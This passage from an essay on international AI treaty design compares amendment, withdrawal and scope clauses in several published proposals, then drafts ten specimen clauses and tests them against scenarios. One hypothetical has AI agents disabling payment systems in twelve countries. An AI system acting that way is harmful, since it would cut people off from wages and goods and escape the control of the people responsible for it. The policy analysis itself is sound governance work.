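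The draft requires a formal amendment for "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of its articles. Every party must accept the amendment, but if the council recommends it, a party that stays silent for 90 days counts as approving. Disputes over whether a revision was fundamental would go to the council rather than a court, even though the council might have made the disputed decision. The draft has no list of forbidden subjects and no expiry date, though members would review the treaty every three years.

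A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other states could still sabotage or bomb its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. A country would therefore have little freedom to refuse the treaty's limits. The terms make sense if one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, but a government that doubts this would be unwise to sign. The drafters offer the text as an illustration and admit that they are not well versed in international law.

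*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's governance team, proposes a fuller version, with an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China. The paper limits how many parties have a say in modifying the agreement so that it can respond quickly. Neither power could easily outvote the other on a council of two, but all the other members would have to accept changes they had no vote on.

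Scholefield and colleagues would have national AI safety institutes revise the compute threshold and allow them to add other measures to it. The institutes could pause development over any "unacceptable risk" from loss of control, "other malfunction risks" or malicious use. The paper counts bias and unreliability as malfunctions and fake content as a malicious use, so the treaty could extend to speech without any mission creep. The paper leaves out risks to jobs, the environment and equality because the proposals it reviews do not deal with them directly, but its recommended provisions do not rule those subjects out. It recommends no rules on amendment or exit, though it offers a list of provisions rather than a complete treaty.

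Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has the standard arms-control exit clause, with six months' notice, but leaves its article on settling disputes blank. Members would meet at least once a year to review the compute threshold.

Finke proposes a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing them. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey specifies conditions that would end the whole treaty. Finke also recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct. A longer notice period could let a country outside the treaty catch up before a departing member was free to respond.

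### A specimen set of clauses

The clauses below would suit a body with an assembly of all its members and a 35-member board:

1. The agency may act only to prevent loss of human control over an AI system, or the use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks, where either could plausibly kill at least 10,000 people.
2. The agency may not regulate, test, rank, report on or make recommendations about the opinions or truthfulness of AI output, or about prices, jobs, market shares or the distribution of computing power. A measure may affect these things only as far as clause 1 requires.
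3. Members keep every power that this treaty does not give to the agency. Only national authorities may give orders to companies.
4. Apart from the annex, this treaty changes only when every member has ratified the change. Silence is never consent. Members that want to do more must make a separate treaty, with its own staff and money.
5. An annex contains the compute thresholds and test methods. The board may change it by a two-thirds vote, but may not lower a threshold more than tenfold in a year. Each change expires after two years unless the board renews it. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer need only report its model and let its government test it, unless the test shows a danger under clause 1.
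6. No interpretation, decision or practice may add to clause 1 or weaken clause 2, however long members have tolerated it.
7. The agency may spend money, including gifts, only on work under clause 1.
8. Any member may challenge any act of the agency before five independent judges, who must give a binding ruling within 90 days.
9. In an emergency under clause 1, three-quarters of the board may suspend the limits in clause 5 for 90 days, and may renew the suspension once.
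10. Any member may leave on six months' notice without giving a reason.

### When the threshold has to fall

If the threshold starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and the computation needed for a dangerous model falls tenfold a year, the board can lower the threshold at the same rate. After three years the threshold would be 10²³ FLOP, and the smallest developers would mostly have to report their models and allow a test.

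If the requirement fell 20-fold a year, as MIRI estimates, after three years a dangerous model would need only an eighth of the computation set by the threshold. The emergency clause could close this gap for up to 180 days. After that, the board could catch up only if progress slowed or every member ratified a looser limit. Until then, the limit meant to restrain the agency would leave a real danger uncovered.

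A limit of 50-fold a year would probably be better. The board could then bring much of the industry under the treaty in one vote, but clause 5 would spare most small firms the costly duties, and the board would have to defend the change again two years later.

### When members want to cover manipulation

After a disputed election, most members might want the agency to limit AI models that can sway large numbers of voters. They could not add manipulation to clause 1 without every member's consent. The staff might instead try to expand the agency's deception tests to measure how well models persuade voters. Clause 2 forbids that, and an objecting government could challenge the expansion before the judges.

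The judges would find it harder to assess a test of whether a model can talk people into specific dangerous acts, such as releasing a virus, because a limit on the test score could still affect political campaigns. Clause 2 requires the judges to ask whether a narrower test would do. They would sometimes wrongly admit a test that restricts ordinary argument, or wrongly reject one that would have revealed a real danger.

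Supporters could still make their own treaty on manipulation, much as the 66 WTO members did with electronic commerce, but clause 4 would keep them from using the agency's staff to run it. A government that did not join that treaty would have no new legal duties.

### When a crisis makes members want more

Suppose AI agents disable payment systems in twelve countries for a week. Shops close and wages go unpaid, but few people die. Most members then want the agency to supervise every AI system used in banking. Clause 1 does not cover this, because the attack was never likely to kill 10,000 people.

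A strict scope clause would not necessarily prevent a response to a danger outside the body's scope, because the members could adopt a new treaty. Governments can act quickly when they are afraid. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect a month later.

But the board would probably find it easier to stretch the emergency clause. Its members could argue that a longer failure would have cut off food and medicine and killed far more than 10,000 people, and they might be right. Three-quarters of them could then lower the thresholds at once and require tests of far more models, including those that banks use. A government could challenge the decision, but the judges might not rule until the first 90 days were nearly over. They might also hesitate to overrule the board while the danger seemed real. Letting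 the judges suspend emergency measures within a week would better protect a government that objects, but it could lead to deaths in a real emergency.

The UN Security Council could also impose wider duties on every country, and under the UN Charter these would override the AI treaty. If all the members wanted to expand the agency, clause 4 would let them. A government that ratified an amendment during a scare could later undo it only if every other member agreed; otherwise it would have to leave. The drafters could reduce this risk by making any amendment adopted within a year of a major incident expire after five years unless every member ratified it again.
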